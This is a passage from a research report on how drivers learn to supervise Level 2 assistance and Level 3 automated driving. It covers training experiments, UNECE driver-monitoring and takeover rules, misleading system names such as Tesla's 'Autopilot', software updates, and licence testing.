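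Knowing more about driver-assistance systems did not seem to make experienced drivers less willing to do other things while the systems were on. In a follow-up survey, DeGuzman asked participants how likely they would be to do so. Among the 150 who had never used the systems, knowledge predicted trust, and trust predicted willingness. Among the 43 owners, trust still predicted willingness, but knowledge predicted neither. A sample of 43 could easily miss a modest effect, and people may behave differently from how they say they would. But if the finding is right, an owner's score on a knowledge questionnaire would be a poor guide to how closely they will watch the road.

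### Learning the limitations

The obvious response is to give drivers an accurate list of what the system cannot do, and the evidence that this helps is quite good for some limitations. DeGuzman reports a 2015 simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which drivers who knew about a particular limitation, such as adaptive cruise control not reacting to stationary vehicles, took over sooner when they met it. The driver behind the fire engine lacks very similar knowledge.

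*The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (2020), from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the research arm of an American motoring organisation, describes a larger test. Seventy-eight experienced drivers aged 25 to 65 drove a simulator at the University of Iowa, built around a full Toyota Camry cab. The car had adaptive cruise control but the driver steered, making it Level 1 rather than Level 2.

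The researchers asked participants about their experience with adaptive cruise control and used the answers to place 39 people in a "strong" mental model group and 39 in a "weak" one. Both groups learned how to turn the system on and adjust it, but only the strong group received detailed information about how it behaves and where it fails in different situations. On a test before the drive, the strong group scored 93 percent and the weak group 66 percent.

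Participants then faced situations that the system might not handle, usually with traffic in the next lane so that they could not easily swerve. The cruise control failed to respond to roadworks, a slow motorcycle, and a vehicle ahead that was off to one side, but it did begin to slow for a slow-moving vehicle.

| Event | Did cruise control respond? | Which group was more likely to switch it off? | Which group was faster to switch it off? |
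|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | No | No difference | Strong |
| Vehicle ahead, off to one side | No | No difference | Strong |
| Slow motorcycle | No | Strong | Strong |
| Slow vehicle ahead | Yes | Strong | No difference |

When the cruise control did not respond, drivers in the weak group who switched it off did so later and came much closer to the obstacle. Collisions were rare but more frequent in that group. For the roadworks and the off-centre vehicle, better knowledge affected how soon drivers intervened, but not whether they did. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety attributes the delay to uncertainty, saying that drivers with a poor grasp of the system waited to see what the car would do and took longer to recognise that it was not responding.

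The strong group was also more likely to switch off the cruise control when it was already slowing for the vehicle ahead. So the training may have made people more cautious in general, as well as better at spotting situations the system could not handle. That may be just as good for safety, although a driver who constantly overrides the system gets little use out of it.

It is hard to say how much of the advantage came from the information. Because the researchers used prior experience to form the groups, the strong group probably had more practice as well as more information. The AAA Foundation emphasizes how little teaching the participants received, but assigning people to the two kinds of training at random would have been a cleaner test. The participants also drove in the same session in which they learned about the system. DeGuzman notes that Beggiato and colleagues found in 2015 that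 drivers forget limitations they do not experience, and a driver may go years without meeting a stopped fire engine.

Recently learning a system's limitations doesn't always prevent crashes either. In a 2018 experiment by Victor and colleagues, which DeGuzman also describes, people drove a real car on a test track with a system that controlled both steering and speed. They had attended a class on its limitations, and the car reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. A stationary inflatable car then appeared in their path, and 30 percent of the drivers hit it. In interviews afterwards, many of them said they had trusted the system or expected it to handle the situation.

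These drivers knew that the system had limits, but apparently didn't believe that the obstacle in front of them was beyond those limits. A longer list of limits would help only if it included the right obstacle and the driver recognised it in time, and manufacturers cannot list everything a trained network will miss.

### Learning who is driving

DeGuzman and her supervisor, Birsen Donmez, proposed a shorter, "responsibility-focused" training. It tells drivers that the system is fallible, that they must always pay attention, and that they should not count on the car to make any evasive manoeuvre, but it leaves out the long list of limitations. The researchers compared it with "limitation-focused" training, which explains the situations in which a system may not work, much as an owner's manual does.

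Their first comparison, published in 2022, took place online because of the pandemic. Participants with and without experience of driver assistance watched one of two videos. They also watched dashcam clips and said how far they would rely on the car in scenes where a driver would or would not have to take over. The researchers measured how well people told the two kinds of scene apart, and separately how inclined they were to rely on the car across all of them. The distinction matters because somebody who wants to take over in every clip will catch every failure without understanding the system.

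DeGuzman found few measured differences between the videos, and those pointed to possible drawbacks of the limitation-focused one. Interviews also suggested that this video could make people who had never used driver assistance less interested in trying it. DeGuzman considers this an unwanted effect because they might miss out on safety benefits. The loss would be smaller if these people would have supervised the car badly, but the interviews can't show whether they would have.

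The second experiment measured behaviour in a driving simulator. One group had no training, one had limitation-focused training and one had responsibility-focused training. All three drove with an attention monitor that alerted them when they had looked away from the road for too long, and all had a secondary task to tempt them to look away. The researchers could compare the trained groups with the untrained group to see whether training had any effect beyond that of the monitor.

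Drivers who had received responsibility-focused training took long glances at the secondary task less often, and took over sooner when a potential conflict with other traffic arose. DeGuzman found no such benefit from limitation-focused training. She counted glances as long if they lasted three seconds or more. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 92 metres in three seconds. The driver behind the fire engine has only about 80 metres in which to start braking, so a single long glance at the wrong moment is enough to make them brake too late.

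The result is promising, but DeGuzman herself describes the support as preliminary. One kind of teaching showed a benefit over no training and the other did not, which is weaker evidence than if the first had done better than the second in a direct comparison. A simulator session is also short compared with years of commuting, and the effect of a message about responsibility may fade just as memory of a list does.

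Stressing the driver's responsibility does not automatically make people use a driver-assistance system less. DeGuzman cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which participants used adaptive cruise control more when basic training on its functions and limits also covered the driver's role. This isn't necessarily overreliance, since a driver who understands the division of labour may reasonably be more willing to use the system.

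Telling drivers they are responsible is not enough. The Tesla owners who let their attention slip knew they were responsible, and the drivers who hit the inflatable car had reminders to watch the road. The responsibility-focused training was more useful because it also predicted that the car would not get drivers out of trouble. This prediction is too pessimistic, since the car usually does slow for traffic, but it is a safe mental model, just as "it holds my speed and does nothing else" is for ordinary cruise control. It reduces boundary knowledge to one worst case that covers fire engines, overturned trailers and anything else the manufacturer failed to think of.

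On this evidence, a Level 2 driver needs to know roughly the following while driving:

- I am driving whenever the system is on, even if it is doing all the steering and braking.
- The car may not react to something in plain view, and the display may not change, so I should act without waiting to see what the car does.
- I can override the system at any time by braking or steering, and I know which functions stay off afterwards.

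Before setting off, the driver also needs to know which roads and conditions the manufacturer intends the system for. Longer lists are useful here, because a driver deciding whether to use the system in heavy rain or on a city street has time to look up the answer and can avoid the problem altogether. The same entry in the manual is of little use to a driver who has to remember it while travelling at 30 metres per second.

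The worst-case rule's one serious weakness is that everyday driving contradicts it. Each time the car stops smoothly behind a queue, the driver has more reason to think the rule is exaggerated, so someone has to keep reminding drivers of it.

### Watching the driver

The car can check whether the driver is paying attention, which avoids depending on the driver's memory. DeGuzman cites a study of everyday driving in which people were five times as likely to browse on their phones when using adaptive cruise control and lane keeping together as when the systems were off. Many of them must have known that they were supposed to be watching the road.

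Regulation 171 requires Level 2 cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The deadlines below come from the original 2024 text and apply when the driver looks away while the car is moving at more than 10 km/h. They are the latest times allowed, and a manufacturer may warn earlier or skip a stage. The distances are for a car travelling at 110 km/h.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do by then | Distance covered |
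|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road, normally with a visual signal and a sound or vibration | 153 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more intensely, always with a sound or vibration | 244 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control immediately | 397 m |
| 18 seconds | Begin bringing the car to a safe stop | 550 m |

The car has more time to respond when the driver lets go of the wheel. It must show a hands-on request within five seconds, or within ten if it can confirm that the driver is still watching the road. It then has another ten seconds to add a sound or vibration, and ten more before it must begin stopping. After a second such stop, the driver cannot switch the system on again for the rest of the journey.

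These rules target drivers who have stopped supervising, and they should catch someone who has fallen asleep or started watching a film. They offer much less protection against a badly timed glance. If the driver looks down just as the fire engine comes into view 150 metres ahead, and the car does not slow, it will hit the fire engine before the first warning is due.

Drivers could also stay under the five-second limit by repeatedly looking away for slightly less time. A person who alternated between looking at a phone for four seconds and at the road for one would be looking away 80 percent of the time without reaching the limit. UNECE requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short glances, but leaves the details to them. Looking at the dashboard, including the car's own display, counts as looking away from the road.

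A more basic problem is that the camera tracks where the driver is looking, while safety depends on what the driver is thinking. UNECE says that monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement", such as when a driver's mind wanders. The regulation does call for additional checks, such as for signs of drowsiness, when a driver has done nothing for a long time. But the monitor may not warn any of three drivers who are all looking straight at the fire engine with their hands on the wheel. One could be about to brake, another could be thinking about work, and the third could have seen the fire engine and be confident that the car will stop.

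Monitoring could help the daydreamer a little, if a reminder to watch the road also brings the driver's mind back to it. It does not help the confident driver, who is already paying attention but has drawn the wrong conclusion. DeGuzman similarly says of the test-track experiment that keeping people's eyes on the road does not ensure that they will judge correctly when to take over. The claim that knowledge cannot keep people attentive is therefore not enough to justify relying on monitoring, because attention cannot replace knowledge either. That claim is also too strong, since the responsibility-focused training reduced long glances among drivers who already had a monitor.

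Better displays might give drivers some of this knowledge when they need it. DeGuzman describes research in which drivers took over faster when a display continuously showed how close the system was to its limits, for instance whether adaptive cruise control could still brake hard enough to keep its distance from the car in front. She notes that such displays were not yet available to drivers. Like every other warning, they can show only the limits that the car can detect, so a display can't tell the driver that the software has missed the fire engine if the software hasn't detected the error.

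Such silent failures are hard to study realistically. Participants in the 2026 simulator experiment by George and colleagues already knew that the software might make dangerous steering errors, whereas an owner driving home from work has not been warned that day. Reaction times in experiments like this one are therefore probably shorter than in ordinary driving.

Driver monitoring is nevertheless becoming standard, and not only in cars with Level 2 systems. Shu (2026) reports in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* that all new cars sold in the European Union must now have a system that warns distracted drivers. This makes sense even if the sceptics are right about what cameras can detect, because drivers who aren't looking at the road cannot use their knowledge of the system.

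### Taking hands off the wheel

The rules have begun to let drivers do less. UNECE's *UN R171* (2024) proposed the first series of amendments to the regulation, covering systems that start manoeuvres themselves and systems that can skip the request to put hands on the wheel. The amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 for the countries that apply the regulation, according to a United Nations notice (2025).

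In November 2025, BMW Group's *Smart, Safe, Symbiotic* (2025) announced the first approval under Regulation 171 for a German carmaker's home market. Its Motorway Assistant lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for longer periods at up to 130 km/h (36 metres a second), but they must remain alert and ready. The driver's duty is the same as before, but the position of their hands, one of the two things the car used to check, is no longer much evidence of whether they are fulfilling it.

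UNECE's *UN R171* (2026) proposed a second series of amendments that would go further, allowing system-initiated manoeuvres away from motorways and during periods when the car is not asking for hands on the wheel, with stricter monitoring of drivers. When the working party discussed the draft in January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was any evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anybody had done evaluations or surveys before changing the rules again. Norway's representative asked a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies in the last. That explains why the amendments came so quickly, but it doesn't answer the question about evidence. The working party's chair said that it would welcome safety data from all delegations.

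Norway also had reservations about the substance. It liked the improved monitoring but warned that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres could bring these systems too close to automated driving. The countries voting on the rules still adopted the second series in June 2026, according to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

Norway worries about what drivers will believe, because a person whose car changes lanes by itself and lets them take their hands off the wheel has good reason to feel like a passenger. The original regulation requires the display for a Level 2 system to be clearly distinguishable from that of any automated driving system in the same car. As the two kinds of system come to feel more alike, drivers depend more on knowing what that display means.

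## Teaching drivers and checking what they have learned

A few sentences can cover what a Level 2 driver needs to know on the road. The hard part is teaching it to millions of people who already have a licence and may never open the manual, and finding out whether the teaching worked. Most researchers check with a questionnaire, which is cheap and gives a clear score but can't show whether a driver who knows the right answer will brake for a fire engine in time.

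### Manuals and videos

Manufacturers put most information about a system's limits in the owner's manual, but reading it may not be enough. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding*, list earlier studies in which drivers learned better with practice. In a 2012 study of forward collision warnings by Koustanaï and colleagues, people who read the manual and practised in a simulator understood the system better and drove more safely than people who only read the manual. In a 2020 study of adaptive cruise control by Singer and Jenness, drivers who practised in the vehicle used the system better than those who had a manual or a video.

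Drivers seem to learn more from video than from text. *Assessing Training Methods for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Autonomous Vehicle Functions* (2024) describes an experiment at RMIT University in Melbourne in which 48 adults learned about assistance functions from video or text and then drove a simulator. The video group used the functions more accurately and had more accurate mental models. But accuracy of use was the share of participants who carried out the required action after a recorded voice prompted them. It therefore mostly measured whether they knew how to operate the functions, not whether they would act without a prompt, as a driver approaching a stopped fire engine must.

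Training also helps only the owners who take it. Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, studied what kind of Level 2 training drivers would engage with. According to a summary from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025), the researchers presented four ideas at a workshop: a booklet, a video on the car's centre screen while parked, a demonstration by a person in the car, and an interactive lesson during a drive. They used the reactions to draft training modules, then held four focus groups with owners of Level 2 cars. The study measured engagement and did not test whether the training worked.

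The video on the centre screen would be the easiest of the four to give to every owner, because it needs no dealer or instructor. The car could keep the system off until the video had played to the end, but that would not show that the owner had watched or understood it.

### The 2025 training experiments

Zhang, Kim and Brennan, at Pennsylvania State University, ran two experiments for the AAA Foundation, each with 60 people. They taught participants about lane keeping assistance, adaptive cruise control and a Level 2 system modelled on Hyundai's Highway Driving Assist.

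The first experiment compared different training content. The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each of three groups, and everyone watched a video on what the systems do, how to switch them on and off, and where they become unreliable, such as in fog or on roads with faded lane lines. One group saw nothing else. Another also learned about drivers' weaknesses, including overtrust and distraction. This added content was close to the responsibility-focused training DeGuzman tested. The third group received feedback on a knowledge test. A computer marked the wrong answers and supplied the right ones, and an experimenter explained the mistakes.

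The second experiment compared ways of teaching. Half of the participants learned from videos and half in a real car. Within each half, some only watched, while others practised, either by answering questions during the video or by driving the car on a closed course and operating the systems.

Knowledge scores generally rose with every kind of training, but some raised them more than others.

| Comparison | Effect on knowledge |
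|---|---|
| Feedback on test answers against the other content | Feedback produced the largest gains |
| In the car against video | Larger gains in the car |
| Practising against watching, with video | Marginally larger gains from practice |
| Practising against watching, in the car | No difference |

If the result in the last row holds up, teaching drivers could cost less. A dealer could demonstrate the system to a buyer in the car and teach as much as a session on a closed course would, at least as measured by a questionnaire.

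After training, participants drove a simulator through short scenarios that included faded lane lines, a dark tunnel, fog and heavy traffic. The researchers told them to switch a system off when they thought it had reached its limits. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that any type of training significantly improved these decisions. Some groups reacted faster or steered better in particular comparisons, but there was no consistent pattern.

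This weak link between knowledge and decisions is the most important result for anyone designing a course, but the design of the experiments limits what we can conclude from it. All the participants received some training, so the experiments compared kinds of training and did not include an untrained group. With about 15 or 20 people in each group, the experiments could also easily have failed to detect a moderate difference.

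The feedback group's lead on the knowledge test warrants similar caution, because the test after training repeated the questions from the test before it, and this group had already seen the correct answers. One true-or-false item stated that lane keeping assistance works well in bright, direct sunlight. Someone who had got this wrong an hour earlier, and heard why, might remember the correction but be no quicker to distrust the car when the sun is low in the evening.

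The researchers also programmed the simulated systems never to fail, even in the tunnel and the fog, so that a malfunction would not influence anyone's decision. A participant who left the cruise control on in the tunnel therefore saw it work perfectly, but the researchers counted leaving it on as a mistake because dim light was on the list of limitations. They gave the same score to a driver who had forgotten the list and one who remembered it but left the system on while keeping a foot near the brake and watching the car ahead, as a Level 2 driver may reasonably do.

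In the AAA Foundation's earlier experiment in Iowa, by contrast, drivers with better knowledge switched the cruise control off sooner when it failed to respond. The two results are compatible, because knowing a system's limits may do little to make drivers switch it off while it seems to be working, but may help them do so sooner once the car fails to slow down.

### Learning from experience

Most owners teach themselves by driving, and they see some kinds of failure far more often than others. Zhang and colleagues cite AAA road tests of five Level 2 systems in which something went wrong about once every 8 miles, and 73 percent of the incidents involved lane keeping. A new owner will probably soon discover that the steering can wander, but not that the car may miss a stopped fire engine.

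The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS* (2023) tested how much the kind of driving experience affects what drivers learn about adaptive cruise control. Sixteen drivers who had never used the system each drove a simulator four times, about a week apart. Each drive contained five events. One group met only routine events, such as slow vehicles ahead. The other group also met rare ones, such as a vehicle straddling two lanes. After each session, the researchers measured what the drivers knew about the system.

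Both groups improved from the first session to the fourth, but those who had met rare events knew more throughout. The group with only routine experience needed all four sessions to reach the level the other group reached after one. With so few participants, the size of the advantage is very uncertain, and answering repeated questionnaires may have led people to notice more. Still, it makes sense that meeting rare events would help, because drivers learn where a system's limits are by encountering them. A simulator can produce these events on demand, without the danger of arranging them on the road.

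Carney, Gaspar and colleagues followed 39 new owners for six months without arranging the events they encountered (*An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers*, AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2022). The owners improved mainly in their knowledge of the system's limitations. They ended up above the group with minimal training in the Iowa experiment and below the group with detailed training.

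That average includes a group of owners with low knowledge who did not improve, and some of them scored lower at the end than at the beginning. A few of these owners were also highly confident. AutoVision News' *Practice Doesn't Equal Perfect* reports that by the end of the study some drivers believed that adaptive cruise control works in all weather, steers the car, and reacts to stationary objects such as construction cones. Safe-D's *Driver Training for Automated Vehicle Technology*, from an American university research programme, similarly found that time with a system changed drivers' behaviour and attitudes but not their knowledge.

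Voluntary training is least likely to reach owners who are confident but know little, since they have no reason to think they need it. A manufacturer that offers an optional course and tests only the people who took it will get encouraging results but miss these owners.

### Messages on the dashboard

A dashboard message can appear at the moment a driver's duties change. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, tested such messages at Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute. Thirty-seven employees from outside its automotive engineering division watched videos of dashboard displays for seven systems, ranging from adaptive cruise control to a fully driverless mode.

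Nineteen participants saw displays with descriptive system names and a short reminder of their role. A Level 2 system was called "Assisted Mode", with a request to supervise and correct it. The other 18 saw names in the style of car marketing, such as "Premium Cruise" and "Ultimate Pilot", and no reminder. Both groups saw the same icons and colours.

| | Descriptive names and reminders | Marketing-style names, no reminders |
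|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the user's role | 73% | 50% |
| Correct answers about who does which part of the driving | 68% | 53% |
| Correct answers about which activities are allowed | 53% | 44% (difference not significant) |
| People who put all the names in order of automation | 6 of 19 | 0 of 18 |

The advantage was especially large for the hands-off Level 2 system. Czupi and Shi suggest that people find it counterintuitive to let go of the wheel and still be responsible for driving. A line of text shown when they let go addresses this confusion, which was Norway's concern about hands-off systems.

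Even with the better displays, participants got more than a quarter of the questions about their role wrong, although they had read an explanation of the roles beforehand and were sitting at a computer with nothing else to do. The study did not test whether people keep reading a reminder after seeing it several hundred times. They might do so if its timing varied, or if it appeared only when the driver's behaviour suggested a misunderstanding, and Czupi and Shi propose testing both.

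### "AutonoDrive" and "DriveAssist"

The German experiment changed the names and added the reminders at the same time, so it cannot show how much the names contributed. The best-known experiment on naming has a similar limitation, but its participants were in a real car.

In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), Singer and Jenness recruited 90 drivers around Washington, D.C., who had never driven with a Level 2 system. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasised its capabilities and convenience. The other half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasised its limitations and the driver's responsibility. Both names referred to Cadillac's Super Cruise. Both sets of materials were accurate and included all important safety information.

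The AutonoDrive group was significantly more likely to believe that the system would respond to hazards the materials had explicitly said it could not handle, including a construction worker standing in the road. They were also more willing to do things like talk on a phone while using it.

Each participant then drove about 31 miles on a highway with a 60 mph limit, with a researcher in the passenger seat. The AutonoDrive group spent more time with their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so that alone was not misuse. But when the system unexpectedly switched itself off, this group was more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond. A car at 60 mph covers about 134 metres in five seconds. Many of the differences in belief remained after the drive, and some had grown.

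A manufacturer can therefore give drivers a complete and accurate list of limitations and still leave them with a dangerous mental model, if everything around the list suggests that the car drives itself. The experiment changed the name and the emphasis together, so it does not show whether a cautious manual could make up for a name that exaggerates what the car can do.

### Tesla's names in California

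Tesla relied on its disclaimers when California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused it of misleading advertising. The DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a sentence used in Tesla's marketing from May 2021 about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and sided with the department. The Daily Dot quotes the judge's reasoning that a reasonable consumer would probably believe a car with Full Self-Driving Capability can travel safely without a human's constant attention, and that "this belief is wrong". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced on 16 December that the department accepted the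 findings but reduced the penalty. The department permanently put aside the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin.

Tesla avoided the suspension. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Carscoops' *Tesla Complied With California Regulators Then Sued Them Anyway* (2026) reports that Tesla also discontinued the Autopilot feature itself in the United States and Canada.

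Four days before that confirmation, Tesla had sued to overturn the decision and regain the right to use the old names. The company argued in its filing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), that it clearly and repeatedly tells everyone who buys or uses the features that the car is not autonomous. The department's finding stands unless the court reverses it.

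Singer and Jenness's participants also received clear statements, and many of those who learned about AutonoDrive still misunderstood it. That doesn't establish what Tesla's customers believed, but it is a good reason to doubt that repeating a disclaimer is enough.

Customers have also sued Tesla. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that on 16 October a US appeals court threw out an order that had let California owners pursue their claims as a class. This is a separate case and does not change the department's decision.

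According to the introduction to UN Regulation 171, manufacturers should not use marketing terms that national authorities have judged misleading. A finding like California's would therefore have some influence beyond the case itself in countries that apply the regulation. The United States does not apply it, and the word "should" makes the provision weaker than the regulation's binding requirements.

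### When an update changes the car

Even if an owner learns everything about the car correctly, some of that knowledge can become wrong overnight when the manufacturer updates the software. The examples below are hypothetical.

| What the driver correctly believed | What the update changes | What may happen |
|---|---|---|
| One pull of the lever starts both speed control and steering | One pull now starts speed control only | The driver lets go of the wheel and the car drifts out of its lane |
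| The car slows down by itself for sharp bends | It no longer does so on minor roads | The driver waits too long to brake |
| The car does not stop at red lights | It now stops at most of them | The driver brakes anyway at first, then begins to rely on the car |

The last change is an improvement, but it may be the hardest to teach because drivers must replace a simple, safe belief with one qualified by "most".

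When updates are frequent, drivers cannot learn from experience how reliable each version is. Suppose again that a driver comes up to stopped traffic ten times a week, and that the manufacturer changes the software every month. The driver then has about 43 encounters with each version. If a new version fails in 1 of 1,000 encounters, the driver has about a 4 percent chance of seeing a failure before the next update. If it fails in 1 of 100, the chance is still only about 35 percent. The driver will also tend to count smooth stops under earlier versions as evidence about the current one.

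UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, requires manufacturers to tell users an update's purpose and any changes to the vehicle's functions before the update runs. Afterwards, users must be able to find out what changed, including any related changes to the manual. UN Regulation 171 provides for an identification number for the software relevant to a Level 2 system's approval, which helps authorities keep track of what they approved.

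A manufacturer could meet its duty to inform the driver with a page of text that the owner dismisses. The notice would be more useful if it started with changes to the controls, because no general rule covers those. The worst-case rule, that the car may not react and the driver should act without waiting, remains correct after all three updates in the table, but a driver can't learn from it that the lever now works differently. A driver who missed that change could believe that the car was steering when nobody was.

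### Licence tests and compulsory instruction

Regulation 171 puts no duties on drivers, and UNECE suggests two ways to fill that gap. One is to update driver education and reassess drivers so that they can operate these systems safely. The other is to standardise displays, messages and ways of overriding the system, so that a driver who has learned one manufacturer's system can use another's. Standardisation would leave less to teach, which is especially useful for people who rent or share cars.

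The European Union's new driving licence directive, adopted in October 2025, adds assistance systems to what learner drivers must know about, along with subjects such as blind spots and phone distraction. Member states have until November 2028 to write it into national law and another year before they must apply it.

The advantage of a licence test over every other method is that nobody can skip it, but most people take it only once, when they are young. Someone who passed in 2005 and buys a Level 2 car in 2030 will never see questions added since, and someone who passes in 2030 may be using very different software ten years later. The test is therefore better suited to knowledge that lasts than to details like what a particular lever does. It can cover who is responsible for driving at Level 2, and why a smooth record proves little about how a car handles rare obstacles.

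Knowledge of a particular car is better taught before first use. The car could keep the system locked until a driver had completed a short lesson and answered some questions, and could repeat the questions after an update that changed something important. The lock would have to apply to each driver separately. Otherwise, once the first owner had passed, a partner, a teenager or the next buyer could use the system without taking the lesson. A lock would also make a particular company responsible for teaching buyers, a responsibility that the Dutch driving examiners found missing.

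### What a test should ask

The value of compulsory instruction depends on the test at the end. True-or-false questions are easy to mark, but they reward drivers for memorising exceptions, and the Penn State experiments give little reason to expect that drivers with higher scores will make better decisions. Such a test can also fail a safe driver, such as one who doesn't know whether the car recognises a stopped motorcycle but brakes for anything stationary.

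Asking people to predict whether the car will cope has the same problem. At Level 2, the important thing is how soon the driver acts when the car does not. The hazard clips in the British theory test are close to the right exercise. An examiner could film similar clips from a car with Level 2 assistance switched on and the display showing that everything is normal. In one, the car would keep driving towards the stopped fire engine, and the candidate would have to click while there was still enough room to brake, although a real driver would need to see the danger sooner to have time to move a foot to the pedal.

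The clips would have to include ordinary traffic that needs no intervention, or candidates could pass by clicking all the time. The British test gives no marks for a clip to anyone who clicks continuously or in a pattern. The obstacles should also differ from those in the lesson, to check whether candidates have learned a rule or only an example. If the lesson showed a fire engine, the test could show an overturned trailer.

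Watching clips is still easier than driving, because candidates know that something will happen within a minute, whereas an owner may have had three uneventful years. To find out whether the test measures anything useful, researchers would have to compare people's scores with how they drive months later, when the lesson is no longer fresh and they aren't expecting an obstacle.

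## Taking over when the car asks, or riding as a passenger

While a Level 3 system is on, it is supposed to stop for a fire engine in the road, and the person behind the wheel may be watching a film. A clip of a car approaching a stopped fire engine would therefore be a poor test for this person, the fallback user, whose task is to start driving when the car issues a takeover request, perhaps after twenty minutes of not looking at the road.

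UN Regulation 157 covers one kind of Level 3 system, which keeps a car in its lane on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) limited these systems to 60 km/h, so drivers could use them on a motorway only in traffic jams. The amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h.

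### A takeover, second by second

Suppose the car is travelling at 110 km/h when its software detects that the lane markings ahead are missing. The regulation calls this an unplanned event, a category that also includes roadworks, bad weather and a load falling from a lorry. The sequence below assumes that the user does nothing and that the car then brakes at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows for this kind of stop.

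| Time since the request began | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, adds a sound or vibration, cuts off the film on its built-in screen, and keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Intensifies the request, which must now include vibration | 122 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Switches on the hazard lights and starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally a controlled stop | 306 m |
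| About 18 seconds | Stands still and stays there until somebody drives it away | 422 m |

The user has to look up, work out what is going on and act, and the regulation doesn't say how long each step should take. Working out what is going on is probably the hardest. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) put eight experienced driving assessors in a "Wizard-of-Oz" car, which a human discreetly drives to imitate an automated car. The assessors thought aloud during takeover requests in real traffic jams. They needed to assess their surroundings at once and also to understand what had caused the request. The regulation requires the car to show a picture of hands and the steering wheel, but text explaining the reason is optional.

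A tap on the brake ends cruise control, but braking with no hand on the wheel does not switch off a Level 3 system under this regulation. To take control, the user must hold the wheel and then either override the system or be detected as attentive. Looking mainly at the road ahead, or looking at the mirrors, is enough to count as attentive. As at Level 2, the check cannot detect whether a user who is looking at the road understands what they see.

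A driver who needed 26 seconds to take over, like the slowest in the research that Calvert, Johnsen and George cite, would find the car already stopped with its hazard lights flashing. That is much better than a crash, but a Level 2 car behind may fail to detect a car stopped in a motorway lane. The amended regulation therefore lets a car change lanes during the manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder.

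The car gives more notice when it knows in advance that it will have to hand over, such as at the exit where the route leaves the motorway. It must ask early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. The simulator experiment in *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation* similarly gave drivers 45 seconds at the end of an automated stretch and 8 seconds after an unexpected event such as the loss of sensors. Real users can't always count on even ten seconds, because the car may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre straight away after a severe failure.

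### What the fallback user has to know

Most of what the user needs fits into four points:

- The system may be used only on certain roads and in certain conditions. The car checks these itself and will refuse to switch on if they are not met.
- A takeover request combines a picture of hands on a wheel with a sound or vibration, and it gets stronger. The right response is to look at the road, check the mirrors and take hold of the wheel.
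- Watching something on the built-in screen may be allowed, but sleeping or climbing into the back is not. The user must stay in the driving seat with the belt fastened.
- If the user ignores the request, the car will stop, possibly in its lane, and will not set off again by itself.

The car enforces much of the third point. It issues a takeover request if the user leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It also checks for signs that the user is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it has not confirmed at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it must warn the user, and after no more than 15 seconds of warning it must issue a takeover request. But it cannot switch off a film on a phone, so the user has to know to put the phone down.

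The list includes nothing about stopped vehicles, overturned trailers or radar echoes because the user would not have time to act on that knowledge. The fire engine comes into view 150 metres ahead, but a car that gave its user ten seconds to respond would travel 306 metres in that time. The software therefore has to stop the car itself. From 150 metres that takes only moderate braking, about 3 metres per second squared, provided that the software detects the fire engine.

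If the car does not detect the fire engine, it will not ask the user to take over. Even a user who understands the weaknesses of radar will be as surprised by the collision as anyone else, because they were watching a film. Such failures can still happen at Level 3, but the driver is no longer watching for them, so people who can act before the car goes on sale need to know what the sensors can miss. UNECE accordingly requires that the system cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. For the 60 km/h version, the manufacturer also had to declare how far ahead the sensors detect other road users, which had to be at least 46 metres, and the testers had to verify the distance.

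### Deciding when to switch the system on

The user has time to think at the start of an automated stretch. Two studies at the University of Southampton tested whether training improves the decision to switch a system on. The researchers described the system as Level 4, but the user had to do some monitoring on dual carriageways or in light rain. On motorways at 50 to 70 mph in dry, dull weather, it drove itself reliably.

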